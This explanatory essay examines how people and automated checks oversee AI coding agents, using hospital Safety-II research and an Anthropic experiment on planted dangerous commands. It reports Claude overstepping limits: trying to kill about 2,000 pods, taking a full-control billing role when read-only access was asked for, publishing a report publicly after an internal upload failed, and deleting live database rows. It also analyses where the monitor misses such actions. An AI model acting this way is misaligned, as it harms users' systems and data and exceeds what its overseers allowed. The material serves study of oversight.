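One reason for the gap may be that some planted images are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate how realistic 600 of them looked. About a third looked unrealistic, either because the software had placed the object badly, such as halfway through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would have hidden it there, such as a gun on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, compared with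 8% of those of bags. Officers who learn to spot bad placement can score well without getting better at finding guns.

Scores at the airport Buser's team studied rose over the four years. The officers may have improved or come to recognise the images, and the data could not separate these explanations. High scores also made the test less informative, because it can't distinguish good officers from very good ones when most score near the top. The researchers advise airports to replace easy images when the average approaches 90%.

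Planting threats also changes how people search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when only 2% of images contained one than when half did. When targets are rare, people become quicker to decide that nothing is there. Airports plant threats partly to counteract this. The same effect can make reviewers more alert during a planted test, so the test can overstate how much they catch when nobody is testing them.

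### Anthropic's test with a dangerous command

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people overseeing an AI would catch a planted dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

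The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that the check let through. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | Check caught it | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
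| Tester missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits the idea that people stop reading after enough harmless requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, and Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when the command appeared.

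A catch rate also means little without the rate at which people refuse harmless requests, because someone who refuses everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't give that refusal rate for the testers. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts, and a person who refused 3% at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones. If the testers refused harmless requests at a similar rate, a catch rate of 17% shows some attention, and one of 5% is not much better than chance.

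### How much a person adds to the check

A company might have both a person and an automated check review every command. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that even a mediocre AI check can make a human reviewer much safer if the two tend to miss different things. In one example, a person who spots 80% of hazards works with an AI that spots 70%. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3).

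In Anthropic's results, adding the check to a human reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 14% to about 90%. But adding a human reviewer to the check would have raised it only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught just six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been unrelated to the check's. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too. Some may have looked harmless. A breakdown by command would help to explain the gap, but Anthropic does not give one.

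The six commands deserve more of a deployer's attention than such a small number usually would. If the testers who caught them had information the check lacked, the company could give the check that information or send similar commands to a person. If the testers refused by accident, there is nothing to learn from these cases. Asking each tester for a reason right after the refusal would have helped tell the two possibilities apart.

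### Obvious dangers and local knowledge

The experiment's setting could have made people look worse or better than they are at work. The testers were not using their own code, so they had nothing to lose if the agent deleted something. An engineer whose customer records are at stake would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which tends to make people try harder, and the danger was clear to anyone who read the prompt.

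The experiment mainly measured whether people were reading, because the danger was clear. The engineer who refused to delete the customer records had to read the command and also know where a colleague kept files. Nobody in an artificial project could have such knowledge, so the experiment could not measure the contribution a company might most want from a human reviewer.

The automated check does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic reported in an earlier engineering post that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed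 set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attentive user has an advantage here because they know what they meant.

The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excluded actions that nobody noticed. If those actions are also harder for the check to catch, its real miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with the check on high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

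Real dangers are also much rarer than planted ones. A tester might see one dangerous command in 50 prompts, while a developer may go for weeks without seeing any. If people miss dangerous commands more often when they are rare, as they do with targets in X-ray images, developers will catch an even smaller share of real dangers than the testers caught of planted ones. Nobody has yet shown this for AI oversight.

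When dangerous actions are rare, most of what the automated check blocks may be harmless. In the earlier post, the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that the check catches 89% of those. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 89 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 18% of the blocked actions would be dangerous. The 0.4% and 89% rates come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. A deployer that counted all 489 blocks as prevented accidents would overstate its success more than fivefold.

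### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Claude had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

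This comparison involves real work and consequences, which the experiment lacked. But it cannot show how often either mode leads to harm, because the sample contains only flagged sessions. Estimating that rate across all sessions would require knowing what share of sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, and how much harm they missed.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual ones:

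| | Manual approval | Auto mode, flagged equally often | Auto mode, flagged three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 24 | 72 |
| As a share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.024% | 0.072% |

Auto mode does worse if the systems flag its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often (6.3 ÷ 2.4). That could happen even if the check has no faults, because auto mode lets Claude work for longer, and longer sessions contain more actions that might trigger a flag. The systems might instead flag auto mode's sessions less often, which would make its real advantage larger than it looks. Anthropic does not publish the numbers needed to tell which is the case.

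Users also choose their mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Many users had set up rules that let commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. The result agrees with the experiment and gives reason to doubt that manual approval protects people well, but it is weaker evidence about how much safer auto mode is.

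### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A company can sometimes estimate how many errors nobody found. Suppose two reviewers read the same set of an agent's code changes without seeing each other's notes. Ana finds 30 errors, Ben finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists.

Ben found 18 of Ana's 30, which is 60%. If he is equally good at finding the errors that Ana missed, his 24 are 60% of all the errors, so the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. The general formula is:

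estimated total = (found by Ana × found by Ben) ÷ found by both = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), which leaves an estimated four that both missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that one reviewer finding an error makes the other no more or less likely to find it. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers share a blind spot. For example, if the code contains another 20 errors of a kind that neither Ana nor Ben would recognise, their counts stay at 30, 24 and 18, and the estimate is still 40, although the true total is 60. If Ana concentrates on security and Ben on billing, they will find few errors in common and the estimate will be too high.

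Anthropic's experiment lets us check the formula, because the number of dangerous commands is known. Treating the testers as one reviewer and the automated check as the other gives an estimate of 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978. The true number was 1,053, so the estimate is only 7% too low. But a company cares most about the dangers that both reviewers missed. Together they caught 943 commands, so the formula implies that they missed 35, but they actually missed 110.

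Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested these methods on software requirements documents with known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected individually. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no method was accurate enough, even those that allow for some defects being harder to find. A deployer with two reviewers should therefore read an estimate of 40 as "probably at least 40". If the estimate implies that many errors remain unfound, that is a good reason to review again, but a low estimate is poor evidence that the work is clean.

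### What a clean audit proves

Suppose an auditor rereads 300 randomly chosen commands that reviewers approved and finds nothing harmful. The sample could still have missed rare harmful approvals. If 1% of approvals were harmful, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The upper limit on the rate of harmful approvals is therefore about 1% at 95% confidence.

There is a shortcut for this, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who reported operations without complications:

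upper limit = 3 ÷ number of cases

If an audit of 300 cases finds no misses, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate at 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. The rule works for samples of more than about 30. A company whose reviewers approve 10,000 commands a month could have a clean audit of 300 and still let through up to 100 harmful ones. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, it would need to audit 3,000 cases without finding a miss.

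Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record puts an upper limit of about 12% on the risk of losing a crew on each flight, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. NASA's managers put the risk at one in 100,000. Even if every flight had been free of damage, 24 flights could not have come close to supporting that figure.

The limit applies only to harm that the auditor would recognise. If the auditor notices half of the harmful commands, the upper limit doubles to 2%. If the auditor cannot recognise the kind of harm that the reviewers missed, more audits won't reveal it.

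A clean audit also can't show that the reviewers are good at catching harmful actions. The invented company's reviewers missed 42 of the 100 harmful actions among 10,000, but an audit of 300 random approvals would find nothing wrong about 28% of the time, mostly because the agent rarely proposed anything harmful.

### How many planted tests are enough

Planted tests measure the catch rate directly, but a handful of them won't do. If reviewers catch two out of ten planted commands, their true rate could easily be 5% or 50%. The usual formula for the number of tests is:

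number of tests = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the catch rate the company expects, *d* is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To measure a catch rate near 14% to within 5 percentage points, the company needs 3.84 × 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 0.0025, or about 185 tests. For a rate near 50%, it needs about 384. With 1,053 tests, Anthropic measured its testers' catch rate to within about 2 points, so sampling error is a much smaller problem than the artificial setting.

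The formula treats each test as independent, so the company should vary the commands it plants. If it used the same command 185 times, it would learn only how well reviewers catch that command, and after a few days the results would mostly reflect that reviewers had told one another about it. The planted commands should also be as hard to catch as real ones. Briand and colleagues cite earlier work on planting faults in software, which found it hard to make them resemble natural ones and argued that planted faults are much easier to find. The company could partly avoid this problem by adapting commands from its own past mistakes.

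The 185 tests give a rate for a whole team. With six reviewers, each would take only about 31 tests, so each person's score would be uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. A reviewer who scored 20% might be no better than one who scored 8%. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about 100 tests per person were enough for a first comparison between officers, as long as the images were not too easy. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard of reliability, which required 159 to 324 tests per person every six months.

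## Reporting good catches and debriefing work that went well

With enough planted tests, a company can learn whether its reviewers stop 14% or 50% of dangerous commands, but the reviewers who missed a command can't learn from that figure what the others noticed. Hospitals have tried several ways of passing on such knowledge, and a small team could copy three of them: a form for reporting a colleague's good work, a short debrief after a job, and a daily huddle. All the results come from hospitals, and most concern what staff felt or did rather than what happened to patients.

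### Learning from Excellence

Staff at a children's intensive care unit in Birmingham, England, started Learning from Excellence in 2014, alongside the hospital's system for reporting errors. It has four steps:

1. Someone sees a colleague do something well and describes it on a short online form.
2. The colleague receives the report, usually within a day.
3. A small team reads all the reports and picks a few that others might learn from. A team member interviews the people involved about what made the work succeed and how to make it happen more often.
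4. The team circulates the lesson or uses it to change how the unit works.

Jones, Isaac and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship*, used the scheme to reduce the unit's use of antibiotics, since heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. From July to December 2017, the project team filed 554 excellence reports for staff who wrote a prescription to a "gold standard" or gave a new antibiotic promptly. The team also held 76 interviews of 10 to 15 minutes each, which also produced ideas for further changes.

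Total use fell by 6.5% compared with the same months of 2016, from 2.15 to 2.01 doses per occupied bed per day. Use of meropenem, an antibiotic that works against many kinds of bacteria, fell by 17.6%. The rate of infections caught in hospital did not measurably change.

The share of prescriptions that met the gold standard rose from 46% to 73%. The team also tried to get staff to record the time of the decision to treat more often, but the rate stayed at 47%. Jones and colleagues suggest that the results differed because of how much feedback each person got. About 30 people write prescriptions, many times a day, while about 300 share the job of recording decision times, so each of them rarely got feedback on it. If they are right, feedback should work better with six people who review an agent's work all day than with a thousand employees who each approve something now and then.

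This project was more disciplined than most uses of the scheme. The team chose the behaviour in advance and checked a sample of beds every day, so it knew how often staff did the right thing as well as how often someone praised them for it. A deployer could do the same for a behaviour such as opening the full text of a billing change before approving it.

### "Save of the month"

Staff at a hospital unit in Scotland used a simpler version, described in *Collaborative approach to reducing cardiac arrests in an acute medical unit* (McGregor, Chohan and O'Reilly, 2017). They chose a patient whose care had gone very well, put the anonymous story up in the staff room, and reviewed the case together. Later they also asked which factors had made the care work, and tested ways to make those factors more reliable.

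The unit's rate of cardiac arrests fell from 4.3 to 1.1 per 1,000 deaths and live discharges. (The 2025 review of Safety-II tools by Birkeli and colleagues prints the first figure as 4.3 per 100, which would make the fall look ten times as large.)

"Save of the month" was one of many changes. The unit also set fixed times for checking patients, put up boards showing when the next check was due, and introduced a checklist for low oxygen. Staff had been writing each patient's target oxygen level in any of four places, but the support workers who measured oxygen looked at only one of them, a chart. Moving the target to that chart probably helped regardless of "save of the month". McGregor and colleagues say they cannot tell which change made the biggest difference, and they collected no data on the effect of "save of the month" alone.

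### What before-and-after studies leave open

Both studies compare a unit with its own past, so neither shows what would have happened without the scheme. The British health service already required hospitals to cut antibiotic use every year. If use in Birmingham would have fallen by 4% anyway, the reports and interviews could account for only about 2.5 of the 6.5 percentage points. Written daily reviews of antibiotics also rose from 36% to 66%, although the team had not targeted them. Jones and colleagues think staff may have become more aware of the issue or changed their behaviour because someone was checking. Either could also explain part of the improvement in prescriptions.

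In Scotland, the "before" period lasted until February 2016, although the project had begun in 2014 and staff were already completing every check in the sampled cases by autumn 2015. The drop in cardiac arrests doesn't coincide closely with the start of the work. But the unit's share of all cardiac arrests in the hospital fell from 26% to 11%, so a hospital-wide improvement can't explain the whole drop.

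A comparison group helps with this problem. In *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture*, Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian recovery unit, where patients wake up after surgery, for 16 months after it adopted Learning from Excellence. They compared its staff surveys with those of a unit that had not adopted it, an intensive care unit in the same hospital. They found no significant effect on work engagement, teamwork, working conditions or safety climate (roughly, whether staff feel able to raise and discuss problems).

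The results for working conditions show how a study without a comparison can mislead. The recovery unit's score improved significantly after the scheme began, by the researchers' own statistical method. But the unit without the scheme also improved, by about two thirds as much in log-odds. Birkeli and colleagues think the comparison unit improved mainly because the hospital hired more staff for it.

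The study's result is weaker than one would expect from the enthusiasm for the scheme, but it doesn't prove that the scheme is useless. The two units treated different kinds of patients, and the recovery unit's scores were high to begin with. The survey had no question about whether staff learned from successful work, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients.

### Why the reports taught so little

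Interviews in the same recovery unit help explain the result. *Implementing Learning from Excellence in a postanaesthesia care unit* (Birkeli, Deilkås and colleagues, 2025) describes group interviews with 24 nurses and doctors six months after the scheme began. Many had enjoyed receiving a report and said colleagues now thanked one another more. Others wondered why they never got one, and one doctor compared the reports to "likes" on social media.

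People learned little from the reports. Each week someone read a chosen report aloud before every shift, but staff did not learn how to communicate well from hearing that a colleague had done so. In the section of the form for what others could learn from the episode, busy staff tended to repeat the praise in different words. One nurse joked that the lesson from a colleague who kept patients moving smoothly through the unit was to do the same.

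Staff also assumed that a report had to describe something extraordinary. They did not think noticing that a patient was getting worse counted, because that was their job. One nurse had kept a patient overnight despite the inconvenience, and the patient then needed another operation. The nurse thought others could have learned from the observations behind that decision, but nobody had reported the case.

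Two reports did lead to a change. They described a meeting in which several specialists had discussed a patient before the ward round, and everyone involved had found it useful. The unit made such meetings compulsory for its sickest patients and tracked for four weeks whether they took place. Both reports described something other staff could repeat, unlike a comment such as "communicated well".

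The doctors in the unit discovered only later that the project team, and sometimes a manager, read their reports. They felt deceived and became less willing to write more. So a company that collects reports of good catches should say from the start who will read them, especially since they often reveal that someone else nearly made a mistake.

### Debriefs that ask what helped and what hindered

A debrief brings in the people who did the work, so nobody has to write the lesson alone. British clinicians developed a debriefing method called TALK, which takes no more than ten minutes. The team picks something to discuss (Target), asks what helped or hindered (Analysis), agrees on what to learn from it (Learning), and decides what to do and who will do it (Key actions). The team can use the same steps whether the job went well or badly.

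In *Okay, let's talk*, Mundt, Gjeraa and colleagues (2020) tried debriefing in operating rooms at two Danish hospitals. Teams held 135 of about 210 possible debriefs, either while the surgeon closed the skin or just before the next patient arrived. The median debrief took five minutes, and participants rated the debriefs' relevance to their work at a median of 6 out of 10.

Some of what they discussed was very specific. One surgeon had made the first cut gently because the anaesthesia nurse had mentioned that the patient bled a lot when the drip went in. A team that hears this can see that it should pass on signs of heavy bleeding before an operation starts.

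Teams reflected on their practice in 78 of the 104 debriefs that the researchers analysed, and in 54 someone said they intended to change something. Some of these intentions were dropped before the debrief ended. One surgeon liked the idea of a briefing before each patient arrived, then gave it up because management would never accept it. The researchers did not check whether teams carried out the rest, or whether patients did better.

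People often ask what went well but don't pursue the answer. Bentley, Meshel and Bajaj (2025), in *Open-access healthcare debriefing videos need to incorporate more Safety-II learnings*, analysed seven videos that professional organisations had published as models of good debriefing after simulated cases. Facilitators followed up 44% of participants' remarks about things that went badly, but only 5% of those about things that went well. When a facilitator asked what had gone well, nobody went on to ask why.

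Suppose the engineer who refused to delete the customer records says in a debrief that the review went well. If the facilitator asks why, the engineer might explain that the approval screen showed the directory's full name. That detail, unlike the general remark, gives the company a reason to keep full names on the screen when it redesigns the tool.

Debriefing after every approval would be impractical. Danish teams that performed many short operations had the same problem with debriefing after each one, and some of them switched to a single debrief at the end of the day. People who review an agent's work could do the same, or debrief after a long session. *How team debriefings can transform anaesthesia culture* (Grande and Kolbe, 2026) lists other common problems with debriefs, including blame, one person dominating, and ending without a conclusion.

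### The daily huddle

Many Swedish hospitals use huddles, short regular meetings of whoever is on shift, to discuss errors and risks. In October 2018 a neonatal intensive care unit in Jönköping introduced a huddle that also covered work that had gone well. The staff called it the Green Line and developed it with Hollnagel's help.

The shift coordinator led a five- to ten-minute meeting in the afternoon, asking questions such as "How have we succeeded today?", followed by "How did you manage that?" Someone noted ideas for improvement. At the end, the group classified the meeting by whether they had learned from ordinary work, learned from a problem, only reported a problem, or not reflected at all.

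Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros (2022), in *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles*, surveyed the staff as the huddles began and three more times over the next two years. Most comparisons of safety culture showed no difference, but staff agreed less strongly in December 2020 than in October 2019 that they spoke up if something was about to go wrong. The huddles may not have caused this, because the unit had changed managers and the pandemic had begun. Only 44 to 59% of staff answered each survey, and there was no comparison unit. The unit had also cut the huddles from daily to twice a week and did not hold all of those.

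In interviews, staff said they found successes hard to discuss. One nurse recalled the group agreeing that it was good they had covered for each other during coffee breaks, but that there was nothing to learn from it. The same answers kept coming up. One survey respondent wrote that nobody dared to say anything negative, so a meeting about success can also make it harder to raise problems.

The clearest benefit came from discussing a failure. Staff had talked in a huddle about a mistake with a drug that came in two strengths. When someone nearly repeated the mistake, a nurse who remembered the discussion caught it before the patient received the drug. If the unit had banned failures from the meeting, the nurse might not have caught it.

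Narrower questions worked better. Staff said the huddles became livelier when they had a set topic, such as what the unit had done to make sure every child got fed. People who supervise AI will probably answer "nothing happened" if they are asked "What went well today?" If they are asked "Which request did you have to look up before you could decide?", they have a particular moment to remember and can explain how they handled it.

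### What a good-catch report should contain

Anthropic's August 2026 article about auto mode describes three harmful actions by Claude that the automated check stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running together on shared computers) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. In the third, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to post it to a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the upload and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

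These accounts are useful as warnings. Any company can read the third one and decide that a failed internal upload must never lead to a public one. But they say little about how the check recognised the danger or how reliably it would do so again. A fuller report on the failed upload would answer the questions in the last column:

| | What Anthropic published | What others would still need to know |
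|---|---|---|
| Cue | Claude tried to publish the report on a public site | Did the check react to the site's address, the contents of the report, or the change of destination? |
| Information available | The upload to the internal drive had failed | Could the check see the user's original request, or any sign that the report was confidential? |
| What nearly let it through | Nothing | Had the user asked Claude to "share" the report, or did an existing rule allow that site? |
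| Whether the catch could be repeated | Nothing | How often does the check stop the same action when the file, site or wording changes? |

The cue matters because it affects which mistakes the check can catch. A check that recognised the address of one public site would miss the same report going to a new site, while one that compared the destination with the user's request would be more likely to stop both. Anthropic says that the check now looks up whether a destination for code is public, private or trusted, but doesn't say whether it did so at the time of this catch.

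Asking what nearly let the error through can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. If the user had told Claude to put the report "somewhere the team can get it", the check might have treated this as permission to publish. This kind of mistake caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier tests.

A company can test whether an automated check would repeat a catch, which a hospital can't do with a nurse's decision. The company could replay the failed upload 100 times in a sealed test environment, with different files, sites and wording. If the check stopped all 100, the upper limit on its miss rate for such cases would be about 3% by the rule of three, provided the variations resembled real requests. If it stopped only 60, the original catch depended a good deal on luck. When a person makes the catch, the company can plant the same problem in other reviewers' work and see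 whether they notice it.

Someone also has to confirm that the action would have done harm. If the report was already public, blocking the upload was a mistake, even if it looked like a good catch. Anthropic calls the attempted upload a data leak, so the report was presumably confidential, but a company reading its own logs can't assume that a blocked upload contained anything confidential.

### Praise, rescues and selected examples

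The Norwegian unit's experience suggests that a company should keep thanks separate from analysis. A reviewer can write one sentence about a colleague's catch, and the colleague can hear about it the same day. The reviewer shouldn't also have to work out the lesson, because the Norwegian nurses found the extra questions a burden and some reported less. Someone with more time can do that by interviewing the people who made a few of the catches.

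Dramatic rescues are another distraction. An attempt to shut down 2,000 pods makes a better story than a reviewer asking a colleague about an unfamiliar file name, but the second happens far more often and is easier for others to copy. One remedy is to ask about problems instead of successes. The 2018 commentary *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* describes "hassle reporting", in which staff write about the everyday problems they met and how they kept care safe. A reviewer who wouldn't claim to have done excellent work may readily complain that the agent sent 40 requests in an hour, and explain how they decided which ones to read.

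The catches a company publishes are a selected sample. Anthropic chose its three examples for an article promoting auto mode, and it doesn't say how many other actions the check blocked inside the company, how many of those were harmless, or how many harmful ones the check missed. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure shows that the check intervenes, but some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

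Even a complete list of genuine catches would be a poor measure of safety. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions in one year and reviewers stop 90 of them. The next year a new version proposes 200, and the reviewers, now busier, stop 120. Good catches have risen by a third, but misses have risen from 10 to 80. A manager who sets a target for good catches would count this as progress. Reviewers could also meet the target by refusing harmless requests and reporting them as good catches.

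## The case for and against Safety-II

Staff often like Safety-II schemes, but few researchers have checked whether the schemes prevent harm. Birkeli and colleagues screened 5,298 records for their 2025 review of the hospital evidence and kept 22 articles, which described 16 tools for learning from work that goes well. Five of those tools had not been evaluated with data.

### What the hospital studies measured

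Seventeen of the articles reported data, all from hospitals in high-income countries and more than half from Britain. Most of the researchers used surveys and interviews to find out whether a tool revealed how people really worked or raised their morale. Few measured what happened to patients. The main exceptions were the projects on antibiotics in Birmingham and cardiac arrests in Scotland.

Staff can approve of a scheme that has little measurable effect. At a French children's hospital, everyone who answered a questionnaire agreed that excellence reports had improved communication between professions, but none of the changes the questionnaire recorded was statistically significant.

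Birkeli and colleagues also rated how well researchers had carried out each study. All five qualitative studies and four of the five quantitative ones did well, but six of the seven that combined the two approaches fell short. A study could rate well without being able to show cause and effect. The Birmingham and Scottish projects both rated well, for example, but each compared a unit only with its own past.

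The review left out FRAM, along with "positive deviance" and "appreciative inquiry", two older methods of learning from exceptional performers, because other reviews already covered them. It also excluded work outside healthcare, so its findings don't apply to the cockpit observations. Verhagen and colleagues report that researchers have used FRAM in a wide range of settings but often struggle to show that the work improved afterwards.

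Birkeli and colleagues conclude that the tools may help people understand everyday adaptations, and that none is clearly better than the others. They want researchers to measure patient outcomes next. Their findings are a reasonable basis for using such tools to learn how people work, but not for promising that they will reduce harm.

### Whether success has anything to teach

Leveson quotes the management scholar Russell Ackoff, who held that all learning comes from mistakes, because doing something right only confirms what we already know. Researchers have tested versions of this idea in studies of soldiers, rocket launches and surgeons, with mixed results.

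Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, followed soldiers through a series of navigation exercises. After each day of training, one group discussed its successes and failures, while the other discussed only its failures. The first group improved significantly more. At the start, soldiers in both groups had richer mental models of their failures than of their successes, with more ideas and more links between them, but this gap gradually closed. People may need prompting to analyse their successes but not their failures.

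The study supports adding successes to a debrief but not dropping failures, because neither group discussed successes alone. It was also a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Soldiers soon find out whether they reached the right place, but an engineer may not learn for months which approvals were mistakes. A debrief on the engineer's apparent successes could therefore include some failures.

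*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from successes faded faster. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) notes that launch failures are high-profile and hard to conceal. This is seldom true of a harmful command that a reviewer approved.

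The statistics behind such findings can be misleading. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the standard method on simulated data in which nobody learned anything, and the method still produced strong evidence of learning. Applying an improved version to real data on liver transplants produced no direct evidence of learning from failure.

To see how this kind of error can arise, suppose 100 companies each launch two rockets, each with a 50% chance of success. About 50 companies fail the first time, and about 25 of those succeed the second time. A researcher who compares each company with its own record will see this group's success rate rise from 0% to 50% after a failure, and the other companies' rate fall from 100% to 50% after a success. Companies will seem to learn from failure and get worse after success, although every result was chance. This is a reason not to rely heavily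 on Madsen and Desai's result, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

How much people learn from a success may also depend on whose it was. KC, Staats and Gino (2013) found that heart surgeons adopting a new technique learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from colleagues' failures than from their successes. If this carries over to AI oversight, reviewers would gain most from reading published accounts of other companies' incidents and thinking about their own good catches.

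### Hospitals that recover better

Research on surgery gives Safety-II some of its best support. Ghaferi and colleagues (2009) compared hospitals' results after major operations on patients with Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. Hospitals with similar complication rates differed in how many patients with complications died, which doctors call "failure to rescue".

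Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 people, and 200 people at each develop a serious complication. At one hospital 20 of the 200 die, and at the other 40 die. A safety team that counted only complications would see no difference between the hospitals. To explain the extra deaths, the team would have to study how staff responded to complications, including in cases where the patient lived.

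Verhagen and colleagues explain that a rescue depends on a team noticing a severe complication in time and managing it well. Hospitals have supported this with scores that flag a worsening patient and emergency teams that staff can call. These measures strengthen recovery, and Safety-II makes it easier to see why they might work.

However, hospitals could also have found the problem by studying failures. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh, 2018) cites an analysis of incident reports, which found that a third of safety-related hospital deaths in England involved poor care of a patient who was getting worse. Hospitals could learn from those reports that rescue was a weak point, but not how staff elsewhere had saved similar patients.

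Two companies whose agents make the same number of mistakes could differ in a similar way. One might restore a deleted database within an hour, while the other might be offline for 30 hours, as PocketOS was.

### Cooper's charge that the emperor has no clothes

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) groups Safety-II with two related movements as the "New View". Cooper says that no peer-reviewed study shows whether any of them reduces injuries at work, and that they bring no new methods for doing so. The evidence includes a review of 472 works on resilience engineering, none of which demonstrated an effect on safety performance, and a review of 46 works on safety management, whose author found no quantitative studies of whether the approach was useful.

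The healthcare studies don't answer this because they concern patients, and the only one with a comparison unit found no effect on staff's views of safety. A better reply is that much conventional safety work has the same problem. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) reports that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve their organisations' results.

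Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, make the same complaint about the whole field. They say that companies adopt new theories before anyone has tested them, and that researchers then elaborate these theories without checking their predictions. Their examples include resilience engineering, Safety-II, behavioural safety programmes and Leveson's own model of accidents. Provan and Rae worked on both papers, so the two verdicts are not independent. Cooper also lists decades of research on older methods, while admitting that some of it is poor. At best, this reply shows that Safety-II is no worse than its competitors.

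Cooper is mostly right that the methods of Safety-II are not new. Companies used briefings, debriefs and observation by colleagues long before Hollnagel coined the term, and airlines were already observing ordinary flights in the 1990s. FRAM is an exception, as Cooper acknowledges. But Hollnagel has described Safety-II as a new perspective and not a new practice, so he can concede the point without weakening his case much. The overlap still makes the evidence harder to interpret, because if a company adopts Safety-II, keeps its existing practices and has fewer injuries, nobody can tell whether Safety-II or the existing practices caused the improvement.

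Cooper also argues that attention to the 99.9% of work that goes right is dangerous because of the 0.1% that goes wrong. In 2019, 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died from injuries at work. At a rate of one in a thousand, 125,000 would have died. This is a good reason not to settle for 99.9%, but Safety-II doesn't require that. It uses ordinary work as a source of information, and someone can study that work because they think one failure in a thousand is too many.

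Cooper's evidence from deep-sea fishing is harder to dismiss. Skippers who make every decision alone keep fishing in more and more dangerous conditions, behaviour that Cooper calls resilience engineering in action. Rates of fatal incidents halve where formal safety structures are in place.

Provan and colleagues would probably disagree. They advocate "guided adaptability", which builds on central rules and planning. Under this approach, safety staff watch everyday work and decide which adaptations to support and which to discourage. They also help managers give up some production when safety margins shrink, and they celebrate a contract that the company lost because its price included the cost of safety. A skipper who has a catch to land and nobody to overrule them works without such central rules, planning or safety staff.

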